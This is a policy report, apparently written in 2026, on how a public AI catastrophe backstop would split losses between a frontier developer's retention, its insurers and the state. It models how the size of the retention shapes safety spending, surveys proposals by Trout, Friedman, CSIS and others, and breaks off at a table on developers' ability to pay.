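# Developer retentions and attachment points under a public AI catastrophe backstop

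## How a backstop divides a loss between developer, insurers and state

A public AI catastrophe backstop is a government promise to pay losses above a stated amount if a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, causes a disaster. Private money pays the losses below that amount. Governments have made such promises before for hazards that insurers would not cover alone. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and for terrorism in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombs in London drove reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) out of the market for terrorism cover. AI backstops have so far only been proposed.

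Lawmakers have to choose the size of loss at which public money starts and how much of the loss below that point the developer pays out of its own pocket. They also have to choose whether the developer's share is a fixed sum or grows with its revenue, market value or computing power.

### One loss, three payers

Suppose a frontier model causes $40 billion of damage. The developer pays the first $1 billion from its own funds, its insurers pay the next $4 billion, and the state pays the remaining $35 billion. These figures are invented, but most proposals share this structure.

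The developer's $1 billion is its retention. The insurers' $4 billion is the insured primary layer. Together they form the first-loss layer, which is $5 billion deep, and the $5 billion mark is the state's attachment point, the amount of loss at which the state begins to pay. Write L for the loss, R for the retention and A for the attachment point. Then the developer pays the smaller of L and R, the insurers pay whatever part of the loss lies between R and A, and the state pays L − A if that is above zero. With R at $1 billion and A at $5 billion, losses of different sizes divide like this:

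| Loss ($ billion) | Developer | Insurers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 35 |
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 195 |

The retention and the attachment point are separate choices. Hold the attachment point at $5 billion and cut the retention to $100 million: insurers now carry $4.9 billion, and the state's bill for the $40 billion disaster is still $35 billion. Raise the retention to $5 billion and the insurers drop out altogether, again without any effect on the state. Now keep the retention at $1 billion and move the attachment point up to $20 billion. The state's bill falls to $20 billion, the developer's direct payment stays where it was, and somebody has to supply $19 billion of cover in between. So the attachment point decides how much the public stands to lose, while the retention decides how much of the private part hits the developer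 directly after an accident. (The developer also pays for the insured layer, through premiums, but it pays them before the loss and in amounts it can plan for.)

The supply of insurance links the developer's retention to the state's attachment point. If the retention is $1 billion, the state starts paying at $5 billion, and insurers will sell only $2 billion of cover, losses between $3 billion and $5 billion are uninsured. The developer has to pay them, so its real retention is $3 billion rather than the statutory $1 billion. If it does not have the money, either the victims are not fully compensated or the state starts paying earlier than it promised. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. It cannot pay the damages it owes, so the prospect of owing them does not fully deter it.

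A developer can also cover the gap with a captive, an insurance company that it owns. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies report by Gregory C. Allen, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. Unless the captive buys reinsurance from outsiders, its money is still the developer's, so its layer counts here as part of the retention.

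Real schemes can have a trigger, a condition that must hold before the state pays anything. If the trigger in the example is $10 billion, the state pays nothing on a loss of $8 billion, even though the loss is above the attachment point, and the developer or the victims bear the $3 billion above the first-loss layer. On a loss of $11 billion, the state pays $6 billion. The state may also pay only a share of the loss above the attachment point. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that under the terrorism program, each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums, the federal government then pays most of the remaining losses, and in many cases the Treasury must later recover what it paid through surcharges on commercial insurance.

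A liability cap limits how much victims can claim from the developer, and it can be far above the point where the state begins to pay. Confusing the two makes it easy to misread the AI proposals, because the largest dollar figure in them is a cap.

### Why a state would make the promise

One reason for the state to take a share is that private insurers cannot hold the largest losses. Insurance pools many risks that rarely go wrong together, such as warehouse fires, but a single defect in a frontier AI system could reach thousands of policyholders at once. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on building an AI insurance market, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that three providers are behind more than 80 percent of deployments. They expect private markets to cope, under strain, with catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but think private insurers could hardly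 cover larger losses, such as those from a collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Friedman, a law student, proposes making AI firms answer for one another's disasters. He doubts that any single AI firm could pay for a disaster as large as Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Without another payer, the victims bear the rest of the loss.

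An AI disaster could also damage the wider economy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Lenders required that cover, so construction projects stopped, and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which $14 billion was loss of life and $42 billion was loss of property. Most of the rest was lost economic activity. They worry that an AI disaster with some $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers withdrew and businesses stopped using AI. That chain of events is speculative, and they grant that terrorism is an imperfect analogy. The risk that insurers would withdraw is better supported, because they did so after September 11.

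The argument that matters most for the size of the layers is that governments already provide an implicit backstop. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that a government cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail or leaving disaster victims without relief, so it is exposed whether or not it passes a law. Even without a formal backstop, there is an attachment point where the developer and its insurers run out of money, but nobody has chosen it or charged for the cover above it. A statute lets the government choose that point, require private cover beneath it and collect a fee. Trout and colleagues add that the nuclear scheme has earned the American government a modest net revenue.

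One objection to a backstop is that a guarantee weakens the incentive to take care (moral hazard). Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism program, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect. Another is that a backstop may be unnecessary. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026, as CSIS reports, that worries about whether insurers can cover AI will turn out "exaggerated or unwarranted", and that a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that a backstop would then never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free guarantee is worth something to a developer even in years without a disaster, because the developer no longer has to buy that protection or plan for that loss. If the developer takes less care as a result, the public is worse off even if the Treasury never pays out.

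The financial case for a backstop also does not extend to existential risks. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof for these risks. No treasury can compensate anyone after human extinction, so a backstop can address that risk only beforehand, through fees and conditions.

### Where the AI proposals put the line

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) is closer to the nuclear model than Trout's other 2024 paper. He wants developers of frontier models to bear liability that is strict (victims need not prove fault), exclusive (nobody else in the supply chain is liable) and limited (it stops at a cap). This liability would apply to Critical AI Occurrences, his term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and developers would have to insure against it. He argues that the cap should be well above what a developer could pay, because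 insolvency already caps liability in practice and a higher legal cap with compulsory insurance improves on that. He suggests that a cap much greater than, for example, $200 billion would not make firms more careful and would only make them do less. Government reinsurance or indemnity would cover risks that are "strictly uninsurable".

Trout uses a $200 billion cap to illustrate where a developer's liability might end. Trout's rule for public money is that it starts where insurance stops. If developers had to carry insurance anywhere near that cap, private markets that strain in the low tens of billions could not sell it, and another payer would have to cover most of the losses below the cap. The rule is also hard to write into a statute, because how much insurers will sell depends on the price, the year and what they expect the government to do.

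Trout's paper on uninsurable risks covers losses above that level. Developers who train models beyond a threshold of effective compute (the number of calculations, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are) would have to join a government indemnity program and pay a fee for each training run. Trout wants the fee to depend on the risk. In the nuclear program, the government set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed factors, which gave operators no reason to reduce risk except by limiting the plant's size. For AI, he would survey experts, including the developers, and pay more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common, a method that under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. Because developers would have an interest in understating the danger, the government would leave out a firm's own estimate when calculating that firm's fee.

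Trout's paper specifies no attachment point or retention. Trout leaves insurers out so that the government can act on developers' incentives directly. If the fee tracked each developer's risk, a large retention would be less necessary, because careless firms would already be paying more. Whether the fee would track risk is very uncertain, and Trout himself calls for more testing of the survey method.

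Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for what he calls tail-risk events. The kind of loss determines which tier covers it, and the abstract gives no dollar thresholds. Stetler's pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, which ordinary insurers handle best, whereas the nuclear industry's pool sits above private insurance and pays only when a disaster exhausts it. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, an article in the Georgia State University Law Review, offers the Price-Anderson Act, the law behind the nuclear scheme, as the model for a government-backed AI framework. Its summary includes neither a dollar amount nor a rule for setting one.

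Friedman keeps public money out entirely. In his scheme the other frontier firms pay what the responsible firm cannot, in shares that reflect how risky each of them is. He borrows the idea from the state guaranty funds through which American insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor. Applied to the $40 billion loss, his scheme would send the last $35 billion to the developer's rivals, which gives each of them a reason to watch the others. He is more explicit than anyone else about how to fix the point where the next payer steps in, and offers several options:

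- the responsible firm has exhausted its ability to pay;
- the judgment exceeds a fixed sum, which he leaves as "$X";
- the loss exceeds some percentage of the firm's maximum capacity;
- a designated authority decides case by case.

He thinks exhaustion best handles moral hazard, because the firm loses everything before anyone else pays. In this report's terms, the retention is then the whole company. But he also sees a case for others paying before the firm is exhausted, since a failing developer might be close to an important safety result, or might sell its staff and assets to someone less scrupulous. Commercial insurance, where a firm can get it, would raise the threshold at which peers start to pay. He does not propose a state backstop, but his proposal is compatible with one, because the peers could cover a layer between the insurers and the state. If they covered losses between $5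 billion and $20 billion in the example, the public bill would fall to $20 billion and the developer's retention would not change.

This division of losses works only if someone sells the insured layer. To address that problem, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes first requiring only the few developers at the very frontier to insure, and only against specific catastrophic risks. Policymakers would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators did. If the developers failed to organise one, the government could threaten to compel insurance companies to offer cover jointly. A mutual would blur the boundary between retention and insurance, since a handful of AI firms would be paying one another's claims.

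Trout and colleagues (2026), who include people from insurers, brokers and AI companies, also favour a mutual, supplemented by catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their principal if a specified disaster occurs. A government backstop would cover losses above these private layers. The closest they come to an attachment point for AI is the threshold already mentioned, the low tens of billions of dollars, beyond which private cover runs out. If the state started paying there, private payers would bear a first-loss layer several times larger than the $5 billion in the example. They are less specific about the developer's own share, and they note that the proportions in their diagram of an AI coverage tower are illustrative.

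CSIS gives the most specific figures, but they have different meanings in the source. CSIS says Trout and colleagues sketch an AI scheme with roughly $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, though, $500 million is the private insurance layer for nuclear power plants, the collective nuclear layer is about $13 billion, and "low tens of billions" describes what private markets can bear. The $500 million is therefore not an estimate of what an AI developer should retain, and since insurers pay it, it is not a retention in the sense used here either.

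CSIS puts less weight on the figures than on the order of payment, in which federal money sits above industry money and never replaces it. It is less settled on which program to copy. Early in the report, Allen calls for a backstop like TRIA, above a retention that the whole industry shares, but his formal recommendation prefers Price-Anderson, where each operator has its own layer. The choice matters a good deal to a developer because an industry-wide retention adds up losses across many companies, and one firm's share could be small even after a disaster it caused.

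He also sees limits to the nuclear analogy. The United States has roughly a hundred power reactors, in known places, under one regulator. A frontier model runs inside millions of business processes, and the contracts around it shift losses away from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under such terms, the hospitals and banks that used a model, rather than the company that trained it, may bear the first $1 billion of a loss. Trout's exclusive liability rule is meant to address this. Without a similar rule, the developer's customers could fund much of a backstop's first-loss layer.

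| Proposal | Who pays before the state | Where public money starts | Number, rule or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, liability paper | Developer, through compulsory insurance | Where risks become strictly uninsurable | Rule; the $200 billion is an example of a liability cap |
| Trout, indemnity paper | Not specified | Uninsurable risks of developers above a compute threshold | Neither for the attachment point; the fee follows compute |
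| Stetler | Private insurers and an industry pool | Tail-risk events | Rule by kind of loss; no amount in the abstract |
| Friedman | Developer, then its peers | Nowhere | Several possible rules for when peers pay, no number |
| *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* | As under Price-Anderson | As under Price-Anderson | Neither in the summary |
| Trout and colleagues | Insurers, a mutual, bondholders | Beyond private capacity | Rule, with a rough range: low tens of billions |
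| CSIS | Private retention, then an industry pool | Above the pool | Numbers: $500 million, then low tens of billions, the former a nuclear figure |

### Bills and official proposals

A backstop for AI catastrophes was still an idea in the summer of 2026. CSIS's review of AI legislation, which runs to August of that year, lists no introduced or enacted bill in Congress or any state that would create one, and Allen advises Congress to "prepare—but stage" such a law. The most ambitious federal text he describes is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors and would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In his account, it puts no public money towards losses.

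China has come closer to an official measure. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines on insurance for science and technology that name AI as a priority sector and call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised policies, with pilots in three regions. CSIS describes the purpose as speeding up adoption, and does not mention an amount above which the state would pay for a catastrophe.

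According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a backstop modeled on TRIA offers more capacity for extreme losses than any private structure, but it has the weakest near-term political prospects because no large correlated AI loss has yet pushed lawmakers to act. Price-Anderson is a partial counterexample. Congress passed it before any American reactor had caused a catastrophe, but insurers had refused to cover the industry at a price the utilities could pay.

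Congress would also be short of data. CSIS wants an incident database first, because it argues that nobody can responsibly calibrate a backstop without loss figures. Carpenter and colleagues propose extending an existing terrorism exercise to AI disasters, which could start sooner. Every year the Treasury gives insurers a detailed terrorist scenario and requires all but the smallest to estimate what they and the government would pay. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues put the current cost of the terrorism program at $4 million to $7 million a year. Their proposal would not commit the state to paying anything, but it would produce estimates of how a given AI loss would split between private and public payers. Anyone choosing an attachment point for AI now would have to do so without those estimates.

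## How the size of the retention changes spending on safety

Even without loss estimates, a legislator can use economists' standard model of accidents to work out how a retention affects a developer's safety budget. In this model, a firm weighs the cost of taking care against the damages it expects to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) applies the model to people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. A backstop creates much the same problem by statute, because the developer knows in advance that it will pay no more than the retention.

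### The developer's calculation and society's

Suppose a developer spends x dollars a year on safety. The chance of a disaster that year is p(x), which falls as x rises, and the loss in a disaster is L. For society, the yearly cost of the risk is the safety spending plus the expected loss, x + p(x) × L. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

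−p′(x) × L = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the probability from one more dollar of spending. It is negative, hence the minus sign.

The developer's own bill is smaller. It pays no more than its retention, R, and it cannot pay more than its assets, W. Leaving insurance premiums aside for the moment, it minimises x + p(x) × min(L, R, W), and so it stops spending when

−p′(x) × min(L, R, W) = 1

A developer has reason to spend the socially best amount on safety only if its retention and its assets are both at least as large as the loss, because it pays only the smallest of the three amounts. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. By the same logic, raising a statutory retention from $10 billion to $50 billion has no effect on a developer with only $10 billion in assets.

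Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that p(x) = 2% × exp(−x/$100 million) and L = $100 billion. With no safety spending, the chance of disaster is 2 percent a year, and each additional $100 million cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent. The first $1 million lowers the probability by about 0.02 percentage points, which is worth $20 million to society but only $1 million to a developer with a $5 billion retention. That developer would only break even, so it has no reason to start spending. Solving the developer's condition gives x = $100 million × ln(exposure/$5 billion), or zero if the exposure is $5 billion or less.

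| Developer's exposure ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ million a year) | Yearly chance of disaster | Spending plus society's expected loss ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 0 | 2% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 69 | 1% | 1,069 |
| 50 | 230 | 0.2% | 430 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.1% | 400 |

A retention of $1 billion, as in the earlier example of one loss and three payers, would have no effect on safety spending here. The retention can still be smaller than the whole loss, since cutting it from $100 billion to $50 billion costs society only about $30 million a year. Cutting it further, from $50 billion to $10 billion, costs about $640 million a year.

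The pattern in the table is close to the one Shavell proved in general in 1986. Under strict liability, a firm with very low assets takes no care, and above some level its care rises with its assets. He also separated the care a firm takes from its decision to engage in the activity. An electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because its expected penalty reflects only the $100 million. Similarly, a low retention can lead a developer to train or release a model whose expected harm is greater than its benefit, even if the developer is then as careful as its exposure warrants.

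Some empirical evidence supports this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental liability that find strong signs of the judgment-proof effect. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 paper on drilling, also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The firms in these studies were much smaller than the leading AI developers and the accidents were much more common, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than it supports any number in the table.

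### What the simple model leaves out

Owners can lose more than the payment to victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits. If liability is the main threat to the firm's survival, it may take more care than a fully solvent firm would. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than its low assets alone would lead it to take, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

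This makes a low retention riskier than the table suggests. Take a developer with $10 billion of assets and expected future profits worth another $40 billion. Without a backstop, a $100 billion disaster would wipe out both, so its exposure is $50 billion and it spends $230 million a year on safety. Now give it a backstop with a $5 billion retention. It survives the disaster, keeps its future profits, and in the model spends nothing. (In practice it might lose many of those profits anyway, as customers left or regulators intervened, which would restore some of the incentive.)

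The case for a large retention also depends on who is harmed. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that if the victims are a firm's own customers, they consider the expected harm when deciding whether to buy, so the firm can charge more for a safer product. Financial requirements then tend to do more harm than good. This market pressure works only as far as customers can judge the risk, and people who never bought the product have no such influence. The case for a large retention is therefore strongest for disasters that hit outsiders, such as a cyberattack on a hospital that does not use the model.

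The table also assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the care the courts require pays no damages, so it has more to gain from reaching that standard. Suppose the courts require $300 million of safety spending. A developer with $37 billion of exposure could spend $200 million and expect to pay another $100 million in damages, or spend $300 million and owe nothing. With any more exposure, it would spend the $300 million. Under strict liability, it would need $100 billion of exposure to spend that much. Shavell found this advantage of negligence in 1986, in a model where care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability has the advantage when care costs money, as it mostly does for a company. A court applying the negligence rule would also have to know that $300 million was the right amount.

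If a firm expects a disaster to bankrupt it, safety is in effect cheaper for it, because the money it spends on safety would otherwise go to victims. T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this could even lead a poor firm to take too much care, though Shavell notes that the effect shrinks as disasters become rarer. With the numbers above and assets of $10 billion, it raises safety spending by only about $0.3 million a year.

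### How much depends on the curve

How much a given retention achieves depends on the curve p(x), which nobody has the data to draw for frontier AI. In the formula used here, the retention has no effect until it exceeds $5 billion, which is the cost scale of safety ($100 million) divided by the starting probability (2 percent). If the cost scale were $10 million, the threshold would be $500 million, and a $5 billion retention would bring about $23 million of spending and cut the yearly probability to 0.2 percent. At the original cost scale, a starting probability ten times lower would raise the threshold to $50 billion. A given retention therefore does less to prevent rarer disasters, which are the kind a backstop exists to cover.

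The shape of the curve also matters, so the next table compares four curves, all starting from a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion loss. The first is the one used so far. In the second, p(x) = 2% / (1 + x/$100 million), so returns to safety spending fall off more slowly at high levels. In the third, p(x) = 2% × exp(−√(x/$100 million)), which makes the first few dollars extremely effective. In the fourth, the only option is a $200 million yearly programme that reduces the probability to 0.5 percent. Each cell gives yearly safety spending and the resulting probability.

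| Exposure ($ billion) | Exponential | Slow decline | Steep start | One programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | $12m; 1.4% | 0; 2% |
| 10 | $69m; 1% | $41m; 1.4% | $32m; 1.1% | 0; 2% |
| 50 | $230m; 0.2% | $216m; 0.6% | $176m; 0.5% | $200m; 0.5% |
| 100 | $300m; 0.1% | $347m; 0.4% | $305m; 0.3% | $200m; 0.5% |

In the third column, a $5 billion retention does lead to some spending on safety. Shavell's 2005 paper assumes a curve like the one in that column, on which the first dollar is always worth spending, so a firm with any assets takes some care. In the fourth column, the developer buys the programme once its exposure passes $13.3 billion, and raising the retention further changes nothing. Jumps like this can also occur outside this example. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) shows that effort need not change smoothly with the terms of an insurance policy, or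 always in the same direction, even when the underlying functions are very well behaved.

Raising the retention from $10 billion to $50 billion changes safety spending substantially on all four curves. Below $10 billion, spending depends heavily on how effective the first safety dollars are, so a legislator who wants a small retention has to believe that they are very effective.

### Whether more exposure eventually stops helping

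Trout claimed that caps far above $200 billion make developers do less without making them more careful. If developers did stop taking more care beyond some amount, there would be no safety reason to set a retention above it.

On the exponential curve, each doubling of exposure adds $69 million of safety spending and halves the probability of disaster. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion of exposure, for example, increases spending from $300 million to $369 million and lowers the probability from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. That doubling raises spending by 23 percent and the next by only 19 percent, so someone who looked only at budgets might conclude that liability had stopped working, even though each doubling still halves the risk.

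The claim holds on the fourth curve, but there spending on safety stops rising once the retention reaches $13.3 billion, far below Trout's $200 billion. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether developers can still buy safety measures that work. I know of no measurement of this for AI, so I read Trout's figure as a judgment rather than a finding. Safety spending also stops rising once damages exceed what an uninsured developer can pay.

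The second half of the claim, that higher damages make firms do less, holds only if safety spending cannot remove all the risk. Suppose 0.05 percentage points of the 2 percent annual probability cannot be removed, and the rest still follows the exponential curve. Raising the developer's exposure from $200 billion to $1 trillion then lowers the probability only from 0.10 to 0.06 percent, but doubles the developer's yearly cost of safety and expected damages, from about $570 million to $1.13 billion. Some developers would leave the market or release fewer models. If a disaster really would cost $1 trillion, though, a firm whose activity is worth less than its expected harm should cut back or leave. The reduction is wasteful only if damages exceed the actual harm, or if the firm's work brings others large benefits for which it is not paid.

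### When a premium can do the retention's work

So far the developer has paid nothing for the layers above its retention. Now suppose that private insurers cover all of the loss between R and L and charge a fair premium, equal to the expected payout. If they can see how careful the developer is, the premium is p(x) × (L − R). The developer's total cost is then

x + p(x) × R + p(x) × (L − R) = x + p(x) × L

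which is society's cost, and the retention has dropped out. With a retention of $5 billion, the premium would be $1.9 billion a year for a developer that spent nothing on safety and $95 million for one that spent $300 million. The developer would spend the $300 million to get the lower premium. It would do the same with a retention of zero.

The result depends on the insurer observing x. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, treated the case where the insurer observes care separately from the case where it does not. In 1986 he applied the distinction to judgment-proof firms. If such firms must buy full insurance and insurers observe care, they take the efficient amount of care. If insurers cannot observe it, the firms take none, since their premium is the same whatever they do and the insurer pays the whole loss. In his example, a utility with $200 million of its own and a compulsory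 $1 billion policy may skip extra inspections or better operator training if neither would affect its premium. Without the policy, it would have its $200 million at risk.

Insurers can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but training and attention are harder to see, and much of AI safety is probably more like these. An insurer can confirm that a developer tested a model before release, but will find it harder to tell whether anyone would have delayed the release over a bad result. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful, because insurers can cheaply test live AI systems by attacking them, and cyber insurers have learned to scan their customers' defences continuously. He accepts, however, that developers may continue to know much more than their insurers. He is replying to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who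 doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that reduce the risk.

In between, premiums reflect some of the developer's care. Let s be the share of any change in risk that insurers pass on in the premium, and f the share that the state passes on in a fee for its backstop. With the state paying above the attachment point A, and a developer that can afford its retention and premiums, its effective exposure is

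R + s × (A − R) + f × (L − A)

and this amount takes the place of the exposure in the tables. Take a retention of $10 billion, an attachment point of $20 billion and a free backstop. If premiums ignore care (s = 0), the developer spends $69 million a year on the exponential curve. If they reflect half of the change in risk, it spends $110 million, and if they reflect all of it, $139 million. Even perfect private insurers cannot get the developer to $300 million, because they have nothing at stake above $20 billion.

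An attachment point of $5 billion makes the problem worse. While the backstop is free, the developer's effective exposure cannot exceed $5 billion, however closely insurers watch, and in the example the developer spends nothing. If the state charged a fee that reflected a fifth of the change in its own risk, exposure would rise to $24 billion and spending to $157 million. Once premiums respond to care, the attachment point determines both how much the public stands to lose, as described earlier, and how much of the loss anyone has a reason to prevent, unless the state charges for its layer.

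Many premiums will depend only on cruder measures, such as company size or the scale of deployment. Trout (2026) thinks these would still do some good because a developer that deploys more pays more, even though a careful developer pays the same as a careless one of equal size. Insurers can also refuse to cover a firm that does not meet a safety standard. This sets a minimum level of care regardless of the premium, an effect the formula does not include.

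A statute cannot rely on developers to choose the right mix of retention and insurance. Shavell (1986) shows that a judgment-proof firm that is indifferent to risk will buy no cover. If the chance of a $100 billion loss is 1 percent a year, full cover costs $1 billion a year. A firm with $10 billion in assets expects to lose only $100 million a year without cover, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

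Second, if insurers cannot observe how much care developers take, the statute may need to forbid developers to insure their retention. Companies already cannot insure against criminal fines, and the Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance altogether, apparently to preserve the deterrent effect of liability. Shavell finds that a ban generally reduces care if insurers could have observed it, and probably increases care if they could not. The retention should therefore be large where insurers cannot observe care, and can be smaller where they can.

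### Losses that have already passed the retention

Once a loss has reached the retention, the developer pays nothing for the rest of it. Suppose a model is causing damage that grows by $5 billion a day, and withdrawing it would cost the developer $200 million a day in lost sales. If the retention is $10 billion and the loss has reached $3 billion, waiting another day costs the developer $5 billion, so it withdraws the model. Once the loss has reached $10 billion, waiting costs it nothing under the scheme, while withdrawing the model still costs $200 million a day. The developer may still withdraw the model because it fears regulators or losing customers, but doing so no longer reduces what it pays for the damage.

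A retention encourages developers to make disasters less likely, but it gives them no reason to reduce damage above the retention. Suppose a safety system cannot prevent a disaster but limits the damage to $30 billion instead of $100 billion. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 percent, the system saves society an average of $700 million a year. It is worth nothing to a developer with a $10 billion retention, who pays $10 billion either way. That developer also cares equally about a 1 percent risk of a $10 billion loss and a 1 percent risk of a $100 billion loss, although the second is ten times worse.

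Making the developer pay a share of every dollar of loss above the retention would help. In the example, a 5 percent share would cost the developer $250 million a day, enough to outweigh the lost sales. It would also raise the developer's exposure to a $100 billion disaster from $10 billion to $14.5 billion, and its yearly safety spending from $69 million to $106 million. The developer must be able to pay, because a firm already bankrupted by its retention has nothing more to lose.

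Just as developers pay nothing more once a loss exceeds their retention, insurers pay nothing more once it passes the attachment point, so they have little financial reason to limit it further. Below that point, they have a strong interest in containing the damage. This may partly explain a pattern described in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which reports that theory tends to favour minimum asset rules when firms mainly control how likely an accident is, and compulsory insurance when they mainly control how bad it is.

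### The case against large retentions

The main argument against a large retention is that it could shut out small firms that ought to operate. Shavell gave the example in 1986 of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who were willing to pay the $100,000 and might have been reasonably careful even with less money.

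In 2005 Steven Shavell showed that the minimum assets required of a firm should always be lower than the harm it could cause. Lowering the minimum slightly from the full amount of the harm lets in firms that have almost enough assets to pay for any harm they might cause, so their incentives to take care are almost right. Some of these firms should have stayed out, but they do very little damage, and the others bring a real gain. Some minimum is still worthwhile if the average firm would gain less from the activity than the harm it would be expected to cause if it took no care. With the figures used here, that expected harm is $2 billion a year.

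A retention keeps developers from operating only if the law makes them prove in advance that they can pay it. Without that requirement, a firm with $1 billion can operate under a $50 billion retention and behave as if the retention were $1 billion.

Letting firms meet the requirement with insurance reduces the conflict between encouraging safety and keeping firms in the market, if insurers can observe how much care firms take. A firm with $1 billion that had to show $100 billion in assets or insurance would pay roughly $100 million for the insurance and $300 million for safety, which it could afford for a time. A rule that counted only assets would exclude the firm at the same level. Shavell proves that whenever insurers observe care, the best requirement that accepts insurance does better than the best asset-only requirement.

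If they do not, either an asset minimum or compulsory insurance can be better, and he gives an example of each. In the first, an accident costs 100 and has a 10 percent chance of happening whatever firms do. A third of firms would gain 15 from the activity and the others 5, so only the first group should operate. An asset minimum of 50 deters the second group, because their expected liability is then at least 5, but it also excludes firms in the first group with assets below 50. Compulsory full insurance costs every firm 10, which deters the second group but lets any firm in the first group operate if it has assets of at least 10.

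In his second example, spending 2.49 on care lowers the probability from 15 to 10 percent. A firm with 50 at stake takes care because doing so saves it 2.50 in expected losses, but firms with only 20 at stake would not. An insurance requirement would have to exceed about 87 to keep those firms out, and a requirement that high forces the firm with 50 to buy cover too. Paying the premium leaves that firm with less than 46.34 to lose, so care would save it less than 2.32 and it stops taking care.

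The exclusion argument is weaker for companies than for the individuals in Shavell's main model. He notes that a firm that can borrow against future profits can pay a premium larger than its present assets, and that the best minimum is higher if firms can raise more capital. Frontier developers raise very large sums. The burden would fall more heavily on their smaller competitors. Trout (2026) expects that, if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks, the largest companies will insure themselves through captives, while smaller ones will go without cover or pay exorbitant premiums.

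## How much a frontier developer could pay, and how much insurers would cover

A developer's solvency and the supply of insurance limit how large the first-loss layer can be. Leading developers can now pay far more than they could a year ago, while insurers still offer very little cover for AI disasters.

### A $20 billion test

In December 2025, Cristian Trout asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion judgment. He based the figure on the insurance market, not on an estimate of AI losses. The largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to cover a few billion dollars each, and he doubts that any company has more than $20 billion of cover in total. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but he says it did not fund the research.

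On figures from mid-2025, he thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail the test. Each had annual revenue and net assets (what a company owns minus what it owes) in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The pages he cites list total assets, so the net figures are lower, but the companies would still pass by a wide margin. He thought startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might too, although he thought it was the most likely of the startups to raise the money. OpenAI would also have depended on its investors, who might have put in more money or rushed to sell. He considered xAI safer because of Elon Musk's personal fortune and the company's computer chips.

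By November 2026 the answer had changed for some of these companies. The table separates four measures that people often treat as interchangeable. Anthropic's cash and revenue figures come from its stock market prospectus, where interim figures are normally unaudited. OpenAI's figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. The other figures are Trout's, from 2025 or earlier unless the table gives a later date. A dash marks a figure that the company does not publish or that Trout does not give separately.

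| Developer | Cash | Net assets | Revenue | Valuation | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $131.7 billion (June 2026) | Distorted by convertible notes | $33.2 billion (first nine months of 2026) | $1.3 trillion (November 2026) | Yes, from cash |
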